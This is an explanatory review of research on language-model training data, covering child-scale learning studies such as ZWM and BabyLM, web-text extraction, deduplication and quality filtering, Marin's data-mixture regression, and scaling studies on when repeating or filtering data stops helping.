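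Four months later, Aw and colleagues reported that their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) had acquired "physical understanding" from the video of a single child. ZWM trains on pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The network receives the whole first frame and a random tenth of the small square patches that make up the second, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Since the first frame shows what everything looks like, the patches from the second mostly show what moved and where.

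After training, the researchers extract information from the network by altering its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they take one patch of the cup and place it slightly to the side in the second frame. The network then predicts a picture in which the whole cup has shifted, and the pixels that moved make up the cup. A similar comparison between the views of a left and a right eye gives the relative distance of two points, and none of this requires labelled examples.

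ZWM trained on BabyView judged which of two points was further away with over 90 percent accuracy. It nearly matched specialised systems at tracking motion in real videos, and it rivalled some systems trained on labelled images at separating objects. It scored close to 100 percent in almost every category of a new test of physical understanding, which showed a hand acting on one or two objects, for instance pulling away the lower of two stacked ones. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when trained on the video in a single pass, in order of the child's age.

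Aw and colleagues' newer test must be much easier than IntPhys2, which would explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. V-JEPA 2, trained on internet video, scored near 100 percent in most categories of the newer test but near chance on IntPhys2. In the newer test, a model predicts what a scene will look like a fraction of a second later, and it is even given the place where the hand ends up. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame. IntPhys2 includes events in which an object is hidden for a while, and a model has to remember the object to notice that something is wrong. Aw and colleagues left such events out because they require memory over many frames. ZWM works with two frames, so it would presumably fail on them too.

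When Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView, it fell short of the near-perfect scores it had reached with internet video. ZWM did well with the same BabyView recordings. Its training objective accounts for part of the difference, because versions that hid equal shares of both frames did substantially worse. The rest came from the procedures the researchers designed by hand to extract answers from the network. When they used a standard method instead, ZWM was only about level with other leading models that learn without labels. Whether recordings make good training data can thus depend on the model, and a developer who judged these by V-JEPA 2 alone would have discarded them.

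### BabyLM: language from 100 million words

BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train language models on as many words as a child might hear. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the standard 100-million-word dataset has 29 million words from transcripts of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest from adult conversation. Entrants may replace any of it. Since 2025, models in the larger track may process at most a billion words counting repeats (typically ten passes through the dataset), which is still 20 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

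A common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model is right if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence. On BLiMP, the best-known collection of such pairs, Bazin and colleagues found a top score of 0.81 for models trained on 10 million words and 0.86 for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score around 0.9. The models did worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite to argue that children couldn't learn grammar from what they hear. On one test of these, where chance is 0.5, a model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and more text of the same kind didn't help.

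Studies disagree on whether speech to children is better training material for language models than other text. An early study in English found that it was. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared it with Wikipedia in English, French and German and found no consistent advantage. Bazin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a wider set of studies. Two copies of one model scored the same on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of either speech to children or Wikipedia, but a different study found that a mixture based on children's input worked better than Wikipedia.

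The competition's winners also moved away from what children hear. The leading entry of 2024 drew equally on the BabyLM dataset, web pages filtered for educational value and synthetic text, so only about 10 percent of its words came from speech to children. In 2025, the winner of the 10-million-word track used no speech to children. These results show that a small model can do well on the competition's tests without childlike input, but not that the other data were better, because the entries also had new designs. The tests measure grammar and general language skills, and speech to children might still be better for learning other things, such as what people want when they talk.

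Many teams also tried to copy the order in which children meet language, starting with short or simple sentences and moving on to harder ones. Curricula were the most popular approach in the 2025 round, but Charpentier and colleagues report that the most effective entries changed the model's design or its training objective. Orderings devised in advance have not brought consistent gains in any of the rounds Bazin and colleagues reviewed, though orderings based on the model's own state during training had more effect. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a separate competition with 18 teams, lists a compact model trained with a curriculum among its top entries, but the ranking doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

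*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the track for text with images outperformed the organisers' own baseline models, and that no entry in the track for learning from a teacher model beat the entries that learned from text alone. The organisers merged both tracks into the main ones for 2026. They also removed toxic material from the dataset, which was assembled to resemble a child's input, after other researchers found that it contained more hateful text than the training data of some larger models.

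### Infants choose what to look at

A child chooses what to look at, whereas a network trained on SAYCam receives whatever frames the researchers feed it. In a 2012 study, Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of simple events and estimated how predictable each event was from those before it. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising, a pattern Kidd and colleagues called the Goldilocks effect.

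Later experiments tied infants' attention more closely to learning. Francesco Poli and colleagues reported in 2020 that eight-month-olds tended to stop looking at a sequence once they were learning little from it. In a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-olds saw a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. They learned a new fact about such a toy more readily than about one that had behaved normally. They also tested the toy, banging it if it had seemed to pass through the wall and dropping it if it had seemed to float. Researchers working on artificial curiosity try to give machines a similar drive.

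The infants' preference only loosely resembles the filter in *When Less is More* that kept text of medium difficulty, because the filter ranks each document once, while what an infant finds too easy changes within minutes.

The recordings already reflect some of the child's choices, since the camera points wherever the head does. A model trained on them benefits from those choices, but they suited what the child knew at the time, and the model may need to look longer at something the child had already understood. Head cameras also miss eye movements, so they record what was in front of the child but only roughly what the child attended to. Aw and colleagues suggest that a future model could learn to choose its own probes of a scene, and that researchers could compare those choices with the head and hand movements in BabyView.

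### What a child has besides the input

Because of evolution, children may be born with some of what a model has to learn from data. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the speech children hear is compatible with endless grammars, so they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Some researchers believe language models have refuted this, since models learn grammar without any such constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because the models that come close to human performance needed far more text than any child gets. They add that the failure of small models doesn't prove Chomsky right either, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed on the same words.

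ZWM suggests that the inborn part could be small, at least for basic vision. Its designers built in a way of learning and a few short procedures for using what it learned, and the network learned everything else from video. Aw and colleagues point out that compact programs of this kind could fit in a genome, which has no room for large amounts of stored knowledge. If they are right, a developer could replace some training data with better design. Nobody has shown how much data this could replace for language or reasoning.

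Su, LeGris and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by acting and comparing their movements with what they then see. Video alone doesn't record what the child was trying to do. ZWM learned some short-term physics without data on actions, which counts against the strongest form of this idea but leaves open whether a child's understanding of hidden objects or weight depends on handling things.

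Parents also point, follow a child's gaze and respond to what the child says, and these cues could explain how children cope with speech that rarely matches what they see. According to Bazin and colleagues, there is evidence that speech addressed to the child matters a great deal for learning English and that overheard speech matters less. Yet the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, seldom speak directly to their young children, who still learn the language. The disappointing results with teacher models in BabyLM are weak evidence on whether such cues help, because the teachers and learners could exchange only text or scores and neither could see.

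The recordings leave out most of a child's life. They contain no touch, taste or smell, and the automatic transcripts that Tan and colleagues used get about a third of the words wrong. If a model succeeds with so little material, the result is informative, because the child's full input would contain everything the model needed and more. A failure is much harder to interpret, because what the model lacked could be in the unrecorded hours, in the other senses or in the child.

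## Experiments that train the same model on different sources and filters

Researchers can train the same model repeatedly, changing only the data, and compare the finished models' test scores. They call this kind of controlled comparison an ablation. Any difference in the scores comes from the data or from chance.

Two runs on the same data can end with noticeably different scores by chance. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, trained a one-billion-parameter model three times on each of two datasets. The average scores were 28.3 and 28.6, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 for one dataset and 1.0 for the other. At this size, a difference of less than a point between two single runs is very weak evidence that one dataset is better, and many reported gains are only one or two points.

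In 2024, DataComp-LM (DCLM) set up a contest based on this method. It supplied 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and fixed the training code and the 53 tests, so entrants competed only on their choice of data. Later experiments often start from the filtered dataset its organisers produced.

### From a web page to training text

Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, in which the text is mixed up with menus, adverts and layout code. A typical pipeline has five steps:

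1. An extractor pulls the text out of the HTML.
2. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same document.
3. Fixed rules remove documents that fail some simple count.
4. A learned classifier scores the remaining documents, and the developers keep those above a chosen score.
5. The developers decide how often to sample each source or topic.

For a web page with a lentil soup recipe, the first step would remove the menu and adverts. If forty other sites had copied the recipe, the second step would keep only one copy. The recipe would pass the rules if its words were of ordinary length and few of its lines repeated, but the classifier might well reject it because it doesn't read like a textbook.

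Creators of public datasets usually pick one extractor and run it on every page. The extractor jusText splits a page into blocks and discards those that look like boilerplate, judging by their length, links and share of common words. Another, resiliparse, uses fast rules about HTML tags. The choice has made little difference in some tests and more in others. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports average scores between 44.0 and 44.7 percent with resiliparse, jusText and a third extractor, trafilatura, but only 40.6 percent with the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies. *FLUX* (2026) reports a larger gap between extractors in a test with smaller models. Models trained on text from trafilatura scored 43.3 percent and those trained on text from resiliparse scored 40.9, although trafilatura produced half as much text and took seven times as long.

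Li and colleagues ran DCLM's deduplication and filtering on the output of all three extractors and compared the pages that survived. They found that 61 percent of these pages survived with only one extractor. The filters judge the extracted text, so a page can presumably fail because its menu is still attached or because half its content is missing. Li and colleagues then pooled the survivors, keeping one version of each page, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on the results:

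| Extractor | Classifier keeps | Tokens available | Average on a broad set of tests | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse | top 15% | 540 billion | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Resiliparse | top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three | top 11% | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three | top 11% for resiliparse, 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

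The largest pooled dataset has 71 percent more text than the strictest resiliparse one. A model trained on it scores about the same on the broad set of tests and 2 points lower on MMLU. Getting nearly as much text from resiliparse alone required accepting lower-scoring pages, which lowered the MMLU score by more than 5 points. Pooling also improved scores when Li and colleagues limited the supply of pages. It helped most when the supply was smallest, because training on more distinct text requires less repetition.

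Some of the extra text is near-copies that the first round of deduplication missed because different extractors rendered them differently. A second round removed 7 to 8 percent of the pooled tokens. The best score then fell by a point for the smaller model and rose by a point for the larger one, which may be chance. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed documents similar in meaning until half the text was left. A model trained on the remainder did no better than one trained on a random sample of DCLM's data, and slightly worse than one trained on a random sample of FineWeb, a more lightly filtered web dataset. Ordinary deduplication had presumably already removed the most harmful copies.

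The fixed rules are cruder. Common ones require an average word length between 3 and 10 characters and allow at most 30 percent of a document's lines to be duplicates, according to Xu and colleagues. An older rule dropped every line without closing punctuation, which removed about 30 percent of all tokens. FineWeb tested such rules one at a time in ablations and replaced the punctuation rule with milder filters. FineWeb2 set the thresholds separately for each language.

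### What a classifier learns to call quality

DCLM trained a small classifier to distinguish examples of good text, mostly answers to questions and instructions, from ordinary web text. The classifier uses the words and short phrases in a document to estimate the probability that it came from the good examples. The strictest version of the DCLM pipeline keeps only the top 11 percent of documents at this step.

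FineWeb-Edu, another dataset from 2024, relies on grades instead of examples. A large language model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model then learned to predict those grades, because running the large model on billions of pages would have been far too expensive.

The DCLM classifier measures resemblance to a particular set of examples, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier predicts another model's answer to a particular question, so neither measures quality in general. *What is data quality?* (2024) lists what makes a document seem good: grammatical prose, many general facts, visible reasoning and the absence of certain topics. Adverts, for instance, may count as low quality just because of their topic. These properties don't all help equally. In experiments that Xu and colleagues review, selecting text for its writing style gave the lowest loss but hardly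 improved test scores over random selection. A method that learned a weight for each property gave educational value the highest weight.

Lee and colleagues' results show where heavy filtering pays off. They trained the same billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens drawn at random either from FineWeb or from a heavily filtered part of DCLM's data. The average over ten tests was 45.1 percent with FineWeb and 52.5 with DCLM, but the difference was very uneven:

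| Test | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 37.2 | 55.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.8 | 34.0 |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 46.4 | 46.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 64.1 | 63.5 |

About nine tenths of DCLM's lead comes from five tests of science, exam and everyday knowledge. It has no lead on HellaSwag or BoolQ. The classifier may not fully explain these results, because the two datasets also differ in how their creators extracted and deduplicated the text. The classifier's examples of good text were mostly answers, so DCLM's data may also have made the model more familiar with quiz formats.

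*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly narrow benefit from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The researchers used it to select text from three web datasets and trained models of three sizes. Compared with random text, the selected text raised scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, by a relative average of 11 percent. On the other seven tests, the average change was between −0.6 and +1.1 percent.

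### Better scores without better modelling

Leo Gao reported in 2021 that aggressively filtering training data with a classifier lowered a GPT-like model's scores on a wide range of tasks. He suspected that the classifier's score was only a rough measure of quality, and that selecting too strictly for a high score eventually makes the data worse.

In a related result cited by Xu and colleagues, Saada and colleagues (2025) found that filtering with a classifier can raise a model's test scores without lowering its loss on the text the classifier was trained to recognise as good. This seems paradoxical, because training on text that resembles the good examples should make the model better at predicting them. Their explanation is that the selected text resembles only a filtered part of the good examples.

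An invented case shows how this happens. Half of the good examples are encyclopedia articles and half are clear explanations from forums:

| Kind of text | Share of good examples | Share of the web | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Forum explanations | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Everything else | 0% | 79% | 0 |

The best possible classifier ranks text by the ratio, because a high ratio is the strongest evidence that a document belongs with the good examples. No cutoff on this ranking reproduces the even split between encyclopedia articles and forum text in the good examples. If the developer keeps the top 1 percent of the web, the training set contains only encyclopedia articles, so the model gets better at encyclopedia articles and may get worse at forum text. If the developer keeps the top 21 percent, about 95 percent of the training set is forum text.

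In Li and colleagues' table, a stricter filter on resiliparse text clearly raised the MMLU score and left the broad average about the same. This looks more like a shift towards exam knowledge than a general improvement. Their strictest filter still kept the top 11 percent, so the results don't show how strict a filter should be.

Saada and colleagues' criticism has a good answer if the developer has chosen the right tests. Xu and colleagues define a document's quality relative to a target. By that definition, a filter that raises scores on the target has found better data even if the loss on the good examples doesn't fall, because those examples were only a means of finding useful documents. The answer is much weaker for a general system, because a filter can remove useful documents about whatever the tests don't cover, and the scores won't show it.

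Loss on a broad sample of text would cover more than a list of tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed it as a common measure for comparing developers' models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it ignores post-training and varies with the dataset and the tokenizer. An ablation can avoid the last two problems by using the same tokenizer and the same held-out text for every model. Loss on the training data itself does not help in choosing a mixture, because some kinds of text are easier to predict. Dial (2026) warns in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* against comparing the training losses of two models because one had trained on more code, which lowers the loss.

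### Grading clusters and rewarding variety

Busa-Fekete and colleagues used a large model to filter documents without training a small classifier to imitate its judgment. They turned each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and arranged the documents in a tree of clusters, from broad at the top to narrow at the bottom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded up to 100 random passages from a cluster. If the average grade was high enough, the method kept the whole cluster, and if it was low enough, the method discarded it. Otherwise, it repeated the process on the smaller clusters inside. The model had to grade less than 10 percent of the text.

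This works as long as similar documents tend to be about equally good, and the grades did become more uniform further down the tree. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Selected text beat random text by 1 to 5 percent in relative terms, averaged over eight tests. The method also beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier with the two smaller models but only matched it with the largest. The researchers call this comparison inconclusive because different language models supplied the grades for the two methods. The results for C4, one of the three datasets, are puzzling because C4 contains 173 billion tokens, so selecting 172 billion of them should remove almost nothing.

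A classifier grades each document separately, so it can't notice that it has already kept a thousand like it. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the variety of a whole set. For each document, they computed the change that training on it would make to the last two layers of a small model. Two documents that call for nearly the same change are partly redundant, even if they share few words. The diversity score of a set is

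$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where λᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along the *i*-th independent direction. If four documents all call for the same change, *V* is 1. If each calls for a change unrelated to the others, every λ is 1/4 and *V* is 4, so the score can be read as an effective number of different lessons.

Their method, Spokes, gives every document a weight and adjusts the weights to make

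$$\alpha \ln Q + (1-\alpha)\ln V$$

as large as possible. *Q* is the average grade from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and α sets how much the grade counts. The developer then keeps the documents with the highest weights. In a pool drawn from DCLM, 500,000 random documents had a diversity score of 315, and the same number chosen for variety alone scored 489 points higher. Models trained on 100 billion tokens gave these averages:

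| Selection method | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Quality grade only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Combining the two worked best on both datasets, although the combined DCLM selection had a lower average grade than the one chosen by grade alone (2.95 against 3.18). This fits the criticism that the documents a classifier scores highest are too similar to one another.

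On FineWeb, quality filtering did worse than random selection only because of one test, BoolQ. The filtered model scored 49.5 percent on it, about the same as guessing, while the model trained on randomly selected data scored 64.1. Without BoolQ, the quality filter would beat random selection by about a point, and the combined method would beat the quality filter by 0.6 points instead of 1.9. Lee and colleagues identify the computing needed for the gradients (the changes each document would make to the model) as a key limitation. They expect developers to reuse the selected data in several large training runs, which would spread that computing across them.

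### Adding a source and leaving one out

Filters choose among documents that are already in the pool, while other ablations test whether a whole kind of material belongs there. Li and colleagues collected web pages with data tables and made them 20 percent of a training mixture, with DCLM's filtered web text as the rest. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia:

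| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Web text only, with twice as much training | 1.1 |
| With table pages from jusText | 1.6 |
| With table pages from trafilatura | 3.7 |
| With table pages from resiliparse | 11.9 |

The pages were the same in all three mixtures, but jusText usually deletes tables and trafilatura loses the contents of some cells. A developer who had used jusText would have concluded that table pages are nearly worthless. Models trained on jusText's version of pages with code also scored up to 3.6 points lower on a programming test than models trained on the other extractors' versions.

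General benchmarks can miss a gap of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*, an earlier DCLM model and Meta's Llama 3 performed about equally well on general benchmarks, but Llama 3 was far better with tables. Training on the resiliparse pages closed 73 percent of the gap on tables.

Training on code seems to improve more than programming ability. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared models pretrained with and without code. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2 percent in relative terms on reasoning tests in ordinary language and up to 4.2 percent on tests of world knowledge. These gains came from the best of several recipes, and the models had at most a few billion parameters.

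Adding images to the training data has not shown a comparable benefit for language in the small models of the BabyLM competition. These results don't establish how much a large system would gain from images, and testing that would have to include tasks that require sight.

A developer may also leave out sources for legal reasons. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed or public-domain text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books and transcripts of audio. Two models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens of it, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. The models differed in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it shows that a model can match those 2023 systems without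 unlicensed text.

### Marin's 200 buckets

Testing sources one at a time becomes impractical when there are more than a hundred, and the value of one may depend on how much of another is in the mixture. Marin, an open model-building project at Open Athena, faced this problem in 2026. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, and a training budget of 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

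*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens came from a few large producers, whose data derive from public archives such as Common Crawl. The rest included research papers, books, mathematics problems, illustrations stored as code and records of AI agents at work. The team used only datasets whose licences were broadly permissive or whose creators explicitly allowed model training.

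Many of the datasets overlapped, so the team deduplicated all of them together, which removed 2.13 trillion tokens. To keep test answers out of the training data, the team also dropped documents that shared 13 consecutive words with the benchmarks. That removed another 13.66 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion.

The team then used one model to group the remaining documents into 40 topics by meaning and another to place each document in one of five quality bands, which made 200 buckets. The boundaries between the bands differed for prose, code and mathematics, so that code didn't have to resemble prose to be rated highly. The team kept the low bands in the pool because, as Held puts it, much of what a model encounters in the world will be messy. Marin therefore didn't need to set a minimum quality in advance. A bucket could get a large share of the training tokens, a small one or possibly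 none.

To set the shares, the team trained just over 1,000 small proxy models on different mixtures and tested them. It then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the test score from the shares:

$$\text{score} \approx f(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{200}), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of tokens drawn from bucket *i*. Once the team has the formula, it can predict the score of a new mixture with almost no compute and search for the mixture with the highest predicted score.

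In a made-up example with two buckets, prose and code, three small models train on 20, 50 and 80 percent code and score 40, 46 and 44. The simplest curve through these points (a parabola) peaks at about 57 percent code, a mixture that none of the models trained on, with a predicted score just above 46. With 200 buckets, 1,000 runs provide only about five runs per bucket share, so the regression has to assume that the score changes smoothly and that most buckets don't interact in complicated ways.

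Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, has tested a similar approach. It reports that its mixture was 12 percent better on its tests than no mixing and three times as data-efficient. It says recomputing the whole mixture whenever a dataset changes takes a lot of compute, and it has developed ways to reuse most of an earlier result.

### What proxy runs can miss

A small run may repeat data less often than a large one. Suppose a bucket holds 20 billion tokens of excellent mathematics and makes up 2 percent of the mixture. A proxy run of 10 billion tokens draws 200 million tokens from the bucket and can do so without repeating a page. A run of 18 trillion tokens draws 360 billion, so the model trains on every page 18 times. The proxy run therefore measures the value of fresh mathematics, which may be much higher than that of the eighteenth repetition. Researchers can correct for this by shrinking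 the bucket in proportion to the run.

Small models also score at about chance level on some tests. All the billion-parameter models in Li and colleagues' main comparison of extractors scored between 24 and 26 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A regression fitted to those scores would not show which data help with exam questions. Researchers usually respond by choosing tests on which small models show some ability, but the data mixture then favours skills that appear in small models. The skills that appear only in large models may matter most for a system meant to match people in all areas.

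The ranking of datasets may change with model size, even where small models do well enough to be compared. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' method lost its advantage over the FineWeb-Edu classifier between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the active part of Marin's model is nearly six times larger than that. Filtering may also become less useful with much more compute.

A regression that targets test scores will also favor any bucket that contains the answers. Marin's developers found test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in an earlier mixture. Searching for matching runs of 13 words catches exact copies but would miss reworded or translated questions.

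The large run is rarely a clean test of the proxies. Marin's model finished pretraining in November 2026, and Dial reports that the team updated the data mixture partway through and later moved to another phase of it. Testing whether the regression had led to a good mixture would require training a second model of the same size on a different one.

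## Scaling studies of when filtering stops helping

Most of the experiments described so far trained models on less text than a strict filter leaves, so the models rarely had to repeat any. The largest training runs need more. DCLM's full pipeline cuts a pool of 240 trillion tokens to about 3.8 trillion. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 rule for minimizing loss with a given amount of computing, a model should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need about 20 trillion tokens, or more than five full passes (called epochs) through DCLM's filtered text. The developer can either repeat the good text or add worse text, and the better choice depends on how much the model gains from repeated tokens.

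### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, many of them on repeated web text. Their largest model ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. Repetition kept helping up to about 16 epochs, and the gains then faded fast. Their formula for this gives the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

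$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and *R*\* is a constant they estimated at about 15. However often the text is repeated, it can't be worth more than about 16 times its size in fresh text.

The formula shows why the best filter may depend on the amount of training. Suppose a pool holds 100 billion tokens and a strict filter keeps the best 10 billion:

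| Tokens trained on | Filtered text is worth | Whole pool is worth | A filtered token must be better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 |
| 100 billion | 78 billion | 100 billion | 1.3 |
| 400 billion | 149 billion | 372 billion | 2.5 |
| No limit | 160 billion | 1,600 billion | 10 |

With little training, filtering helps if the text it keeps is even slightly better than average, but with unlimited training, each token it keeps has to be worth ten ordinary ones. The example treats quality as a multiplier, and it probably understates the harm of heavy repetition because the loss can never rise in its formula. Some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through. The researchers recommended filtering only noisy datasets and, when text is scarce, repeating it and adding computer code, which could replace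 up to half of the text without lowering scores on language tasks.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones was about

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens, counting repeats, and *N* the number of parameters. This gives between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about eleven at 300. They also measured how much higher the loss was than with the same amount of fresh text. The difference was nearly proportional to

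$$z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where *R* now counts all epochs, including the first. A filter that keeps a quarter of the pool turns two epochs into eight for the same amount of training. That makes *z* 28 times as large, because the repeats go up sevenfold and the distinct text shrinks to a quarter. The cost also grows with the size of the model if the text stays the same. On a fixed set of a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A strict filter should therefore hurt a large model sooner than a small one.

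*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite trend for high-quality sources within a larger mixture, where bigger models did best with somewhat more repeats. The kind of text mattered more than model size. Chai and Xiong argue that the direction of such trends depends on what researchers hold fixed. In their experiments, the best number of epochs barely changed when the supply of text grew along with the model.

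Paraphrasing the text with a model is an alternative to repeating it. According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), paraphrasing works better than plain repetition for small models with little data, but worse for larger models with more data.

### Two earlier answers about filtering

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the ranking of filters can reverse as training continues. They trained versions of CLIP on a pool of 128 million pairs of images and captions. One filter kept the 10 percent of pairs whose captions best matched their images. After 128 million training examples, the filtered model was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the unfiltered one, averaged over 18 tests. After about 450 million, the unfiltered model was more accurate. By then the filtered model had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times,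 and the unfiltered model three or four times. Similarly, when they varied the strictness of a second filter, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent of pairs worked best for the shortest runs and keeping the top 40 percent for the longest.

The numbers don't apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing images with one another's captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool. Their "unfiltered" pool had also been through some basic cleaning.

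Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about language models in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, and their results favoured strict filtering. They compared RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered web dataset, with the top tenth of it as ranked by DCLM's classifier. Ten epochs on the top tenth beat one epoch on the full dataset at several compute budgets. This required stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, making it harder for a model to memorise its training text. With the usual weight decay, a model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 after ten epochs on the top tenth. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for a single epoch on ten times as much text of the same quality.

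They also varied the number of copies of each document. When good text was plentiful, one copy of each top-rated document worked best. When it was scarce, the best method gave higher-rated documents more copies, up to five.

In this comparison, Fang and colleagues trained on the looser dataset for only one epoch and gave their largest model only 20 tokens per parameter. They expected the result to reverse if text became much scarcer than computing, because a couple of epochs of RefinedWeb would then probably beat heavy repetition of the strict dataset. Their finding is therefore good evidence for strict filtering at the budgets they tested, but they do not claim that it holds at all budgets.

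### Training on the whole pool

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested filtering when compute is nearly unlimited and concluded that "the best data filter is no data filter". They could not train on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's pool, so they filtered random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. A filter that keeps 13 percent of the pool also keeps about 13 percent of a sample, so the balance between quality and repetition stays roughly the same. This avoids the difference in repetition between small and large runs, to which *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes failed predictions from small experiments.

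They trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, adjusted the weight decay, and kept lengthening the runs until the loss levelled off or they ran out of computing. They then compared the lowest loss each dataset could give, whatever it cost to reach. On the smallest sample, they tried five filters from DCLM's pipeline:

| Filter | What it removes | Share kept | Tokens left of 670 million |
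|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents with many duplicated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier doesn't recognise as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, plus similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | Near-copies, and whatever a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% | 14 million |

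For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filters. This happened sooner with larger models. With the smallest model, the unfiltered sample never beat the first four filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 epochs. Overall, the unfiltered sample went from giving the worst results at low compute to giving the best at high compute.

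The unfiltered sample still did better when Mohri and colleagues tried 100 million tokens of DCLM text, more than RefinedWeb had. They added this run because the comparison with DCLM-Baseline seemed unfair, as 14 million tokens are very few for a model with a billion parameters. They measured the loss on held-out text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic dataset called Cosmopedia, all much cleaner than the raw web, so the choice of test did not favour unfiltered text.

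They then repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger samples. For the model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text took much longer to win as the sample grew:

| Sample | Epochs before unfiltered text wins | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

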